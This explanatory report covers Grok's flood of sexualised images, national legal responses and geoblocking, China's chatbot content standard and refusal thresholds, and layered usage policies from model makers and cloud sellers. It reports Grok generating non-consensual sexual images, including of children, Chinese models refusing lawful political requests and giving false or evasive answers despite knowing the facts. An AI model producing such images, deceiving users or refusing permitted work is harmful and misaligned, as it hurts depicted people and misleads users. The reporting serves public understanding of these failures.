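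The requests multiplied after December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both businesses, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. By January 3, a post on Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot writes its own posts, so this is weak evidence of what anyone at xAI had found.

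On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use the account to undress people in images. X did not stop the account from making such edits until the following week.

### How many images

Researchers reached different estimates mainly because they counted different things. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. They used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether these were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

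The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The count included men and children, and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Women made up 81% of these people, so about 43% of the images showed women wearing very little, which is close to the lowest estimate.

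None of these figures measures the number of victims, because the Center did not assess whether people had consented to the edits (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*). The three million may include pictures that users requested of themselves.

The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but 23,000 is near the middle of the plausible range. Countries also differ on whether a sexualised picture of a clothed child legally counts as child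 sexual abuse material.

### What xAI's policy said

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited the worst of these images. It banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising children and violating people's privacy. A picture of a stranger in a bikini might not be pornographic, but it could still violate her privacy.

The policy did little good because Grok carried out the requests anyway. Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X publicly held users responsible, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. Users who ask for such pictures deserve blame, but xAI decided which requests Grok would refuse, and Grok's own account published the results.

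### How governments responded

| Place | Legal basis | First formal step, 2026 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Information technology law and its rules for platforms | Notice to X, January 2 | X removed posts and accounts |
| Indonesia | Rules against prohibited content on online services | Blocked Grok, January 10 | Restored access on conditions, February 1 |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act | Blocked Grok, January 11 | Restored access, January 23 |
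| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Investigation of X, January 12 | Still open in October, with narrower scope |
| California | State laws on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Investigation of xAI, January 14 | Ordered xAI to stop, January 16 |
| European Union | Digital Services Act | Proceedings against X, January 26 | Still undecided in December |

Indonesia and Malaysia got results fastest, by blocking Grok. Malaysia's regulator had already sent notices to X and complained that the company relied mainly on users to report bad images. Both countries lifted their blocks after X promised or introduced further safeguards. The blocks gave the governments leverage without a long investigation, but they also stopped people from using Grok for homework or translation for two or three weeks.

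India threatened X's legal immunity for what users post, which a platform can lose if it ignores its duties under Indian law. The country's information technology ministry demanded that X remove obscene material and submit a compliance report, according to Zeale. Indian officials said X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. In February the government tightened the rules for all platforms, which now have two hours instead of 24 to act on a person's complaint about an intimate image.

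California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took action against xAI as the maker of the images. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but probably not for pictures that their own systems make. In a letter, Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the illegal images.

The British and European cases are slower because both concern whether X had adequate systems. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert.

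During the investigation, the regulator found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the problem, and in October the regulator set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content. It is still examining whether X did enough about illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. At that point it had not issued a provisional finding, but it planned another update before the end of the year.

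The British case also has a large gap. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok app and website for creating illegal images. If a man used Grok on X to undress a colleague in a photo, Ofcom could ask whether X had done enough to prevent it, but not if he used the Grok app and kept the picture to himself. The privacy regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI, which can cover how they used people's data.

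The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of building Grok into its service and took steps to reduce them. X should also have sent a special risk report before introducing features that critically affected those risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service.

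By early December none of these governments seems to have fined X or xAI over the images. The Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers, according to IT-Online. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

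### New laws against nudification

Existing laws mostly punished people who shared intimate images. On February 6 Britain also made it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers had promised in January to ban the supply of "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), platforms in the United States and Britain must now remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

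Since December 2 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without their explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, so it would handle a case about Grok on X.

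The ban covers an app that advertises undressing. It also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures from it and the provider has no adequate safeguards. The European Union lists possible safeguards in the law's preamble, including cleaned training data, refusal training, classifiers and usage restrictions. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A clause like xAI's can be one such safeguard, but it is no defence if the model keeps producing images the clause forbids.

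The ban would not cover many of the pictures that prompted it, because it excludes realistic images in which the intimate parts are hidden and nothing sexually explicit is happening. A woman whom Grok puts in a bikini would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection. British law goes somewhat further, because its definition of an intimate image includes parts of the body covered only by underwear, though people could still argue about whether a bikini counts.

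Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not vigorously enforced its existing ones. But the Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce risks apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. The new ban can cover small nudification sites, which those duties exclude, and Grok's own website, which they may exclude.

Her doubts about enforcement are better founded. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU when the ban took effect, although it was only in its first week, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their platforms.

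Some sites will be hard to reach even with determined enforcement. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. The owner of such a page may not run any AI system. The researchers want the ban to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models.

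### The turn to geoblocking

On January 14 X stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere. It also blocked Grok on X from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where these were illegal. Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, which he considered the American standard, and that this rule would also vary with each country's laws.

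Regulators do not necessarily object to this approach. When it opened its case, Ofcom (2026) stressed that British law "does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see". A provider can keep a function available where it is legal, and a government gets its law obeyed without imposing it on people abroad.

However, the provider has to turn each law into a setting. X named no countries in its announcement, and few statutes specify whether a computer may draw a real person in a bikini. Someone at the company has to decide whether Britain's rule on underwear includes swimwear, then make similar decisions for every other country. If the lawyers are unsure, the company can block too much in a small market with little harm to itself, or allow too much until a regulator complains.

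The restrictions also covered only part of the product. Conger and colleagues found in late January that people could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that the app still digitally undressed real people. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, and Clubic reported that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly.

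### One rule for the world or one for each country

Suppose a provider offers an image generator in three invented countries. All three prohibit sexual images of children. The Republic also prohibits deepfakes that undress real people without their consent. The Federation bans all nude images of imaginary adults but has no deepfake law yet. The Kingdom has a deepfake law like the Republic's and also makes it a crime to mock a head of state.

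| Kind of image | Republic | Federation | Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Real woman undressed without consent | Illegal | Legal | Illegal |
| Nude of an invented adult | Legal | Illegal | Legal |
| Cartoon mocking a head of state | Legal | Legal | Illegal |

The provider could forbid everywhere whatever any of the three countries forbids. It would block all four kinds of image and never break a law. Women in the Federation would gain protection that their own legislature has not given them. But a painter in the Republic could not get a nude study, and a newspaper there could not get a cartoon of its own president, because of laws passed by legislatures that people in the Republic did not elect. Each new country the provider entered could only add to the list, so the strictest law on each subject would in effect apply to everyone.

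The provider could instead forbid only what all three countries forbid. Painters and cartoonists everywhere could then work freely, but the provider would ban only sexual images of children. Anyone could undress a neighbour in a photo, although two of the three countries make it a crime. Because the Federation has not passed a deepfake law, citizens of the other two countries would lose the protection their own laws had given them. The provider would also allow nudes in the Federation and cartoons in the Kingdom, so it would break the law in all three countries.

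A separate rule for each country matches all 12 boxes in the table. The painter in the Republic gets the nude she asked for, while users in the Federation cannot get one. In theory, the only people with a complaint are those whose countries have bad laws: the woman in the Federation, whom nobody protects, and the cartoonist in the Kingdom.

This works only if the provider knows where its users are. It usually guesses from a user's internet address, which a virtual private network (VPN) can replace with one in another country. If the Republic has ten million users and 2% of them connect through the Federation, 200,000 people can still make sexualised images of their neighbours. The provider could check payment cards or identity documents instead, but it would have to collect more personal data from every user to identify the few who hide their location.

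Travel causes errors too. A man from the Republic can make the pictures during a weekend in the Federation and take them home on his phone. The Republic's painter, on the same trip, loses a function that she pays for and may lawfully use at home. If the provider instead applied the rules of the country where each person opened an account, the painter could work on her trip, but she would be making pictures that are illegal in the Federation.

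Reposting is a more serious problem, because the location check applies to the person who asks for the picture, not the person in it. A user in the Federation can upload a photo of a woman in the Republic, legally get the undressed version and post it where her colleagues will see it. The provider has applied both countries' rules correctly, but she has been harmed just as if it had no rule. The provider could withhold the post in the Republic, but it would have to recognise every cropped copy, and it has no control over copies on other sites.

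The third approach's errors therefore do the most damage when a picture has a victim. If a nude of an invented adult reaches the Federation, it breaks the law there but exposes nobody. If a cartoon reaches the Kingdom, many people would welcome it. But a photo altered to undress a real woman can harm her from any country, so only a worldwide rule gives her much protection. In the example, such a rule would take away people's legal ability in the Federation to undress strangers in photos, a loss that deserves little weight.

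A provider could combine the approaches by refusing to undress real people anywhere and geoblocking invented nudes. X did something like this in January when it banned such edits worldwide and geoblocked new pictures. Geoblocking was the weak part of its plan, because a new picture of a real woman in her underwear can humiliate her as much as an edited photo.

EU law may also push providers to adopt worldwide rules for pictures of real people. The safeguards it requires must account for foreseeable workarounds, and a VPN is an obvious one. A provider that blocks users in the EU from undressing people in pictures, but allows it elsewhere, might have to show that people in the EU cannot easily get around the block.

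### Turkey's order of 2025

The combined approach requires the provider to decide which national laws to apply worldwide, and whether to obey the others at all. The second question had already come up in July 2025, when Grok, after an update, answered some Turkish users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. On July 9 a court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's content blocked, and the country's telecommunications authority carried out the order. It covered about 50 posts, according to the Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz.

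Technically, this is almost the same task as protecting a woman from a photo altered to undress her. Someone lists which posts or functions to withhold in which countries, and the software withholds them there. When a provider makes its location checks more reliable to protect victims, the checks also work better for a government that wants to silence its critics.

Public power is a better basis than consent for separating the two cases. A president holds public power, which citizens must be free to attack, while the woman has done nothing except post a photo. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), when it found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him of insulting the president. The provider cannot separate the cases by consent alone, because Erdoğan did not consent to the joke either, and a Turkish official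 could add that a president has dignity like anyone else.

That ruling gives a provider a respectable reason to resist an order like the Ankara court's, but Turkey could respond by blocking Grok completely, as Indonesia did six months later for a much better reason. Users in Turkey would then lose all of Grok's answers, not only the insulting ones. A provider that complies can at least withhold only the posts the court has named, only in Turkey, and tell users there that a court ordered it.

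## China's content rules for chatbots

China's government sets out in advance what a chatbot must refuse to write, whereas the court in Ankara acted only after Grok had posted its insults about Erdoğan. A company must also have its service assessed before offering it to the public. American and European providers mostly decide how to turn a law or a clause into an enforcement target. In China, an official standard specifies much of this, including the number of test questions and the share a model may get wrong.

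### From the law to the test

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so a university that uses a model only for its own research is exempt. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with content that many other countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

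The Measures also make a provider responsible, as the producer, for what its service generates. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating it, correct the model by further training and report the matter to the authorities. If people use the service to break the law, the provider must act, for example by warning them or cutting them off, and must keep the records and report the matter too. Most of these duties appear in an American usage policy only as rights of the provider.

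A phrase like "harming the nation's image" is too vague to train or test a model on. In February 2024 TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed guidance in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, which have to pass the standard's test, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

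Any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities.

1. It samples each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters what is left.
2. It trains the model with safety as one of the main measures of quality.
3. It builds a library of forbidden keywords and three banks of test questions, and tests the model's answers.
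4. It files the service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.
5. After the launch, it screens what users type and suspends those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It updates the keywords every week and the questions every month, and assesses the model again after an important upgrade.

A company that builds an app directly on a model that has completed the filing only has to register the app with the local office and show users the model's name and filing number. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings. A year earlier the totals were 611 and 306, according to the think tank CEIAS. The notice doesn't include the number of services that failed, but the test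 hasn't stopped the market from growing.

### What the numbers require

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical information.

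| What the provider builds | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Result the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | None |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | 50 for each risk in those two groups, 20 for each of the others | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each risk in the same two groups | At least 95% refused |
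| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each topic, such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" | At most 5% refused |

If a provider has exactly 500 questions in each of the last two banks and asks the model all of them, the model must refuse at least 475 of the forbidden questions and at most 25 of the permitted ones. A tester may instead draw as few as 300 questions from each bank, which changes the limits to 285 and 15. With a sample that small, a model that would refuse 7% of all permitted questions has about a one in ten chance of passing.

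The second limit is unusual because it restricts over-refusal. A chatbot that declined every political question would score perfectly on the questions it should refuse but fail on those it should answer. Under the standard's main text, providers are to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". American providers choose their own error rates and seldom publish them.

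The 5% limit on refusing harmless questions only partly protects users. It applies to the model as a whole, so a person whose question falls within the 5% has no claim to an answer. The provider also writes the test questions, and the standard doesn't list them, so the limit's effect depends heavily on which bank a question goes into. The regulator's own checks may correct for this. Its teams have audited models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment report.

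The model has to answer permitted questions without creating any of the 31 risks. When someone asks about China's political system, both a refusal and an answer that harms the national image count against the model. The safest response is therefore a bland or official one, so providers have good reason to train their models to give such answers. A tester who counts only refusals would not notice this.

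The 95% and 5% limits are in an appendix marked "for Reference", and the "T" in the standard's number means that the standard is formally a recommendation. A provider would still be unwise to ignore the limits, because the standard exists partly to support the filing process.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Outsiders cannot see the results of the official tests, but researchers have put political questions to the finished models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media.

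When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's was the only Chinese model tested in 2025, and the other three date from 2023.

DeepSeek's model also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some refusals had little to do with politics. For example, DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

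Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Each request had three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The four Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the four American ones included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

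| Where the activity takes place | Chinese models refused | American models refused |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it gave no plan and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused requests about China more often, perhaps because organising people there can be dangerous for the user. The same concern might explain a small part of the much larger gap between the Chinese models' refusals on China and on other countries.

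The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organising people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (32.6%). The difference remained when the activity supported the government, with refusal rates of 53.7% for organising and 23.6% for opinion. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead people to organise.

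The models allowed less criticism than those censors did. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. If an inspector counted such requests as permitted, the models' refusal rate would be far over the 5% limit. But an inspector might class criticism of China's government as harm to the national image, so the models would not necessarily fail the official test.

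Liu and colleagues wrote these requests in English. When they repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20. Part of the reason is that 23% of the models' answers to political requests in Chinese avoided giving the help without openly refusing it, up from 2% in English. A provider worried about the limit on refusals would have a reason to prefer such evasion, but the experiment cannot show that this is why the models do it.

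### Missing knowledge or deliberate rules

A chatbot can fail to answer a question about a protest because its training data didn't cover the protest. Decades of censorship have removed such material from Chinese websites, so a model trained on them will have gaps. Or the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or added a filter that blocks the subject. Researchers use several comparisons to tell these explanations apart.

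One test is to ask the same model in two languages. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole explanation, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one in English. Pan and Xu found that models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions. A model that was simply worse or had less information about China should have done poorly on these too.

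By changing the city names, Liu and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the Chinese models are cautious about everything political. They also asked the models to judge whether requests involved organising people, without carrying them out. Three of the four did this without refusing, and correctly identified 95.2% of purely critical requests as not involving organising. These models could therefore tell criticism from organising, even though they often disregarded the difference when refusing requests.

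A model can also have learned facts that its answers omit or contradict. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on censored subjects, and the models often refused, evaded or made false claims. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answers were true, it identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did, so it had very likely learned the facts.

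Training data still affects a model's answers, especially their tone. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when people ask in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers found this in GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to meet the Chinese standard, so the likely cause is the Chinese text in their training data, much of which repeats official positions.

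The evidence for deliberate restrictions is therefore strong, but none of these experiments proves that the Measures caused them. Companies were already used to censoring their websites. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that came out before the Measures took effect, refused least, but it also had a more academic background. More direct evidence comes from the regulator, which reported in its account of a 2025 enforcement campaign that companies including 360 had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content.

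### What remains when the weights leave China

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a company in Milan can download one and run it on its own computers. If the company serves nobody in mainland China, the Measures do not apply to it. The keyword library and account monitoring remain on the original provider's servers, but the download includes whatever the developer trained into the model.

Companies differ in how much censorship they train into the model itself. *R1dacted* (2025) found a strong pattern of censorship in DeepSeek's R1 when researchers ran it locally. The researchers then gave all 10,030 of their prompts to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13. Both companies work under the same law, so a provider apparently has some choice between training a restriction into the model and leaving it to a filter. But the count includes only clear refusals, so it would miss false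 or evasive answers like those Alibaba's Qwen3 models gave in the later study.

The company in Milan can also retrain the model. For Qwen3, two of the most effective methods were further training on general examples of honesty and putting a few sample answers in the prompt, though no single technique removed all the false answers. A skilled developer can therefore recover much of the information the model contains, but someone who uses a finished product may not realise there is anything to recover. Critics have raised this concern about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen.

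American models generally do not have the same restriction. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims that are critical of China, such as the statement that Taiwan is de facto independent. Ten of the models helped with these claims at least as often as with other political claims, or less often by under 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 helped with the claims about China 83% of the time, compared with 70% for harmless claims.

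### Rules that one model cannot satisfy

A company in Shanghai that wanted to offer a public chatbot based on Claude would have to screen questions and answers for content that undermines national unity. Having Claude do the screening would break Anthropic's usage policy, which forbids using its models to identify content to censor for a government. The company could buy a filter elsewhere, but it would still need Claude to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions. But Claude readily helps with claims that the regulator would probably forbid.

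A model that gives the same answers everywhere cannot satisfy both sets of rules. For example, it would be risky for a provider in Shanghai if its model called Taiwan de facto independent, but a user in Taipei would have good reason to object if the model denied that it was. The Chinese standard requires a provider to disclose the service's general limitations, but it does not require a notice in each answer affected by local law, which OpenAI's Model Spec calls for.

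Foreign governments have restricted DeepSeek mainly over its handling of user data rather than China's content rules. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on those grounds on January 28, 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Within about ten days, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had barred the service from government departments or devices. New York, Texas and two other US states banned it from state-owned devices, according to GZERO Media. The Czech Republic later barred its public administration from using DeepSeek, and Germany asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

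DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files in China, where a provider may have to report what people do with its service. The Measures impose this duty on services offered to the public in mainland China, but Italian regulators cannot easily check how Italians' data is treated in China. According to another Fortune report (2025), China's government replied that it opposes the "politicization" of trade and technology and has never required companies to collect or store data illegally. That is only partly reassuring, since collection that is legal in China may be illegal in Italy.

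DeepSeek could not satisfy these governments by changing its answers. The company in Milan runs the model itself and sends nothing to China, so it avoids the data problem, but its model may still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

The largest American providers avoid the conflict by staying out of China. A provider's supported-region list names the countries and territories where people may use its models. The provider can refuse or close accounts from anywhere else, which goes further than geoblocking a single function. Claude and ChatGPT are not available in China, according to AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026). China's government also keeps foreign services out. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the Measures provide for technical action against foreign services that do not meet its rules.

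A region list lets the provider avoid censoring its model, but people in China lose the whole service, including help with homework or code that no government objects to. Determined companies can probably also get around the list, as the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation complaint suggest.

Apple has chosen to offer a separate AI service in China. In the United States, it pairs its own technology with models such as ChatGPT. For China, it trained a different model with Alibaba's support and also plans to use Alibaba's Qwen. China's regulator registered the service in July 2026. AsiaOne reports that this would make Apple the first foreign company approved to offer its own AI model there. By mid-October, Apple had not launched Apple Intelligence in mainland China, almost two years after its release elsewhere, according to Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple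 Intelligence in China*.

Two people with the same iPhone may therefore get different answers to the same question, depending on where they bought it or where they live. Apple can obey both governments this way, but few companies could afford to train a second model for one country. A smaller firm would probably use a Chinese provider's model, and that provider would then decide how to meet the standard.

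### Safety or censorship

The stated purposes of the Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights. They call for "equal emphasis on development and security" and direct officials to encourage innovation. The government can point out that much of the standard would be uncontroversial elsewhere. For example, providers must get consent before training on personal information, give users an easy way to keep their conversations out of training data, and offer a channel for complaints.

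The research centre CSET, which translated the standards into English, describes some requirements in TC260's 2024 guidance as widely recognised internationally and others, such as those on questions about China's political system and history, as specific to China's heavily censored internet. In its translation of a draft companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET notes that "safety" includes both preventing physical harm and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Providers cannot choose to comply with only one of these parts.

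The government's best argument is that every country bans some speech and that companies need to know what the law expects of them. The standard specifies how large a provider's tests must be and what score it needs, which is more than most laws on AI do. But it doesn't define its most contested terms. A provider that cannot tell whether a question harms the national image has good reason to refuse to answer it, and people in China can hardly use a chatbot to argue for a narrower definition.

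Critics worry about users who do not know that information is being withheld. Pan and Xu observe that someone who asks about Liu Xiaobo to test a chatbot learns little from a refusal, but a student who has never heard of him may believe a chatbot's false answer that he was a Japanese scientist. Liu and colleagues add that the government also loses information, because officials learn about local problems and corruption from criticism. If providers had to disclose in each affected answer that they had withheld information, the bans would remain, but the student would know to look elsewhere.

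## One model under several companies' rules

China's rules hold one company, the provider, responsible for whatever its chatbot writes. Elsewhere, several organisations may influence a single answer. Suppose the charity that works with drug users builds a chat service for its visitors on Claude. It gets Claude through Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers models from many companies.

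| Who | Rules they can add | Rules they can loosen or remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the developer | Any, through its policy, training or classifiers | Any of its own, for everyone or for approved customers |
| Amazon, the cloud seller | Its own policy for everyone who uses its AI services | Only its own |
| The charity, the operator | Limits on subjects, tone and who may use the service | Defaults that Anthropic lets operators change |
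| The visitor, the end user | Requests for their own conversation, such as plainer language | Defaults that Anthropic and the charity both leave open |
| The US government | Laws, and orders to a particular company | Its own, though as a customer it can also negotiate Anthropic's |

### Amazon's links to other companies' terms

The charity opens an account with Amazon, but its use of Claude also comes under Anthropic's contract. This follows from a sentence in the AWS service terms, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms: "By using a third-party model, you agree to the applicable terms here." "Here" refers to terms written by each model's maker. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic itself sells Claude on Bedrock, under its own licence agreement.

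Lawyers call this link incorporation by reference. If Anthropic changes its usage policy, such as by adding a ban, the change applies to Bedrock customers without anyone signing a new contract with Amazon. ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* warns that model makers can update their policies outside a customer's usual review of its AWS contract. A lawyer who rereads the Amazon agreement once a year could miss Anthropic's changes.

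Amazon adds its own rules. The responsible AI policy of AWS (2025) covers other companies' models and forbids customers from depicting a person's voice or likeness without consent "or other appropriate rights". Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed parody from its ban on impersonation, so a comedian who has Claude write a politician's imaginary speech is safe under that clause. On Bedrock, she would also have to decide whether a written imitation depicts a "voice" and whether satire gives her an appropriate right.

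AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) explains that customers must submit a one-time form about their intended use before first using Anthropic's models. If an organisation's head office submits the form, it covers all of the organisation's accounts, but administrators can still block particular models.

AWS's customer agreement makes the charity responsible for what its visitors do through its account. Anthropic may know little about those visitors. Under an older version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms, Amazon gave Anthropic data on how much a customer used Claude and whether anyone had submitted harmful content, but not the conversations. Under such an arrangement, Anthropic might learn that the charity's account produced many warnings about drugs but be unable to see that the messages asked how to avoid an overdose. For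 Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic began to require that customer data be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around its safeguards.

Small software companies pass these rules on again. *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), from the code editor company Zed, lists the policies of seven other companies: Anthropic, GitHub, Google, OpenAI, OpenRouter, Vercel and xAI. These policies apply alongside Zed's own terms, even if a programmer connects her own account, and each company can update its policy. OpenRouter and Vercel mainly give access to other developers' models, so their policies may refer her to further terms. Klyman found that providers forbid different things, so switching models in one editor can change what she is allowed to do.

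Microsoft took a different approach when it began selling OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. It wrote its own code of conduct, which binds customers by contract, while OpenAI's rules affect them mostly through how OpenAI trained the model. Customers have to obey Microsoft's code even when it bans something that OpenAI's usage policy allows. If Microsoft allows something that OpenAI trained the model to refuse, the model will probably still refuse it. For example, a process server using Azure could have Microsoft's permission to look for a home address and still get a refusal.

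### What an operator can switch on or off

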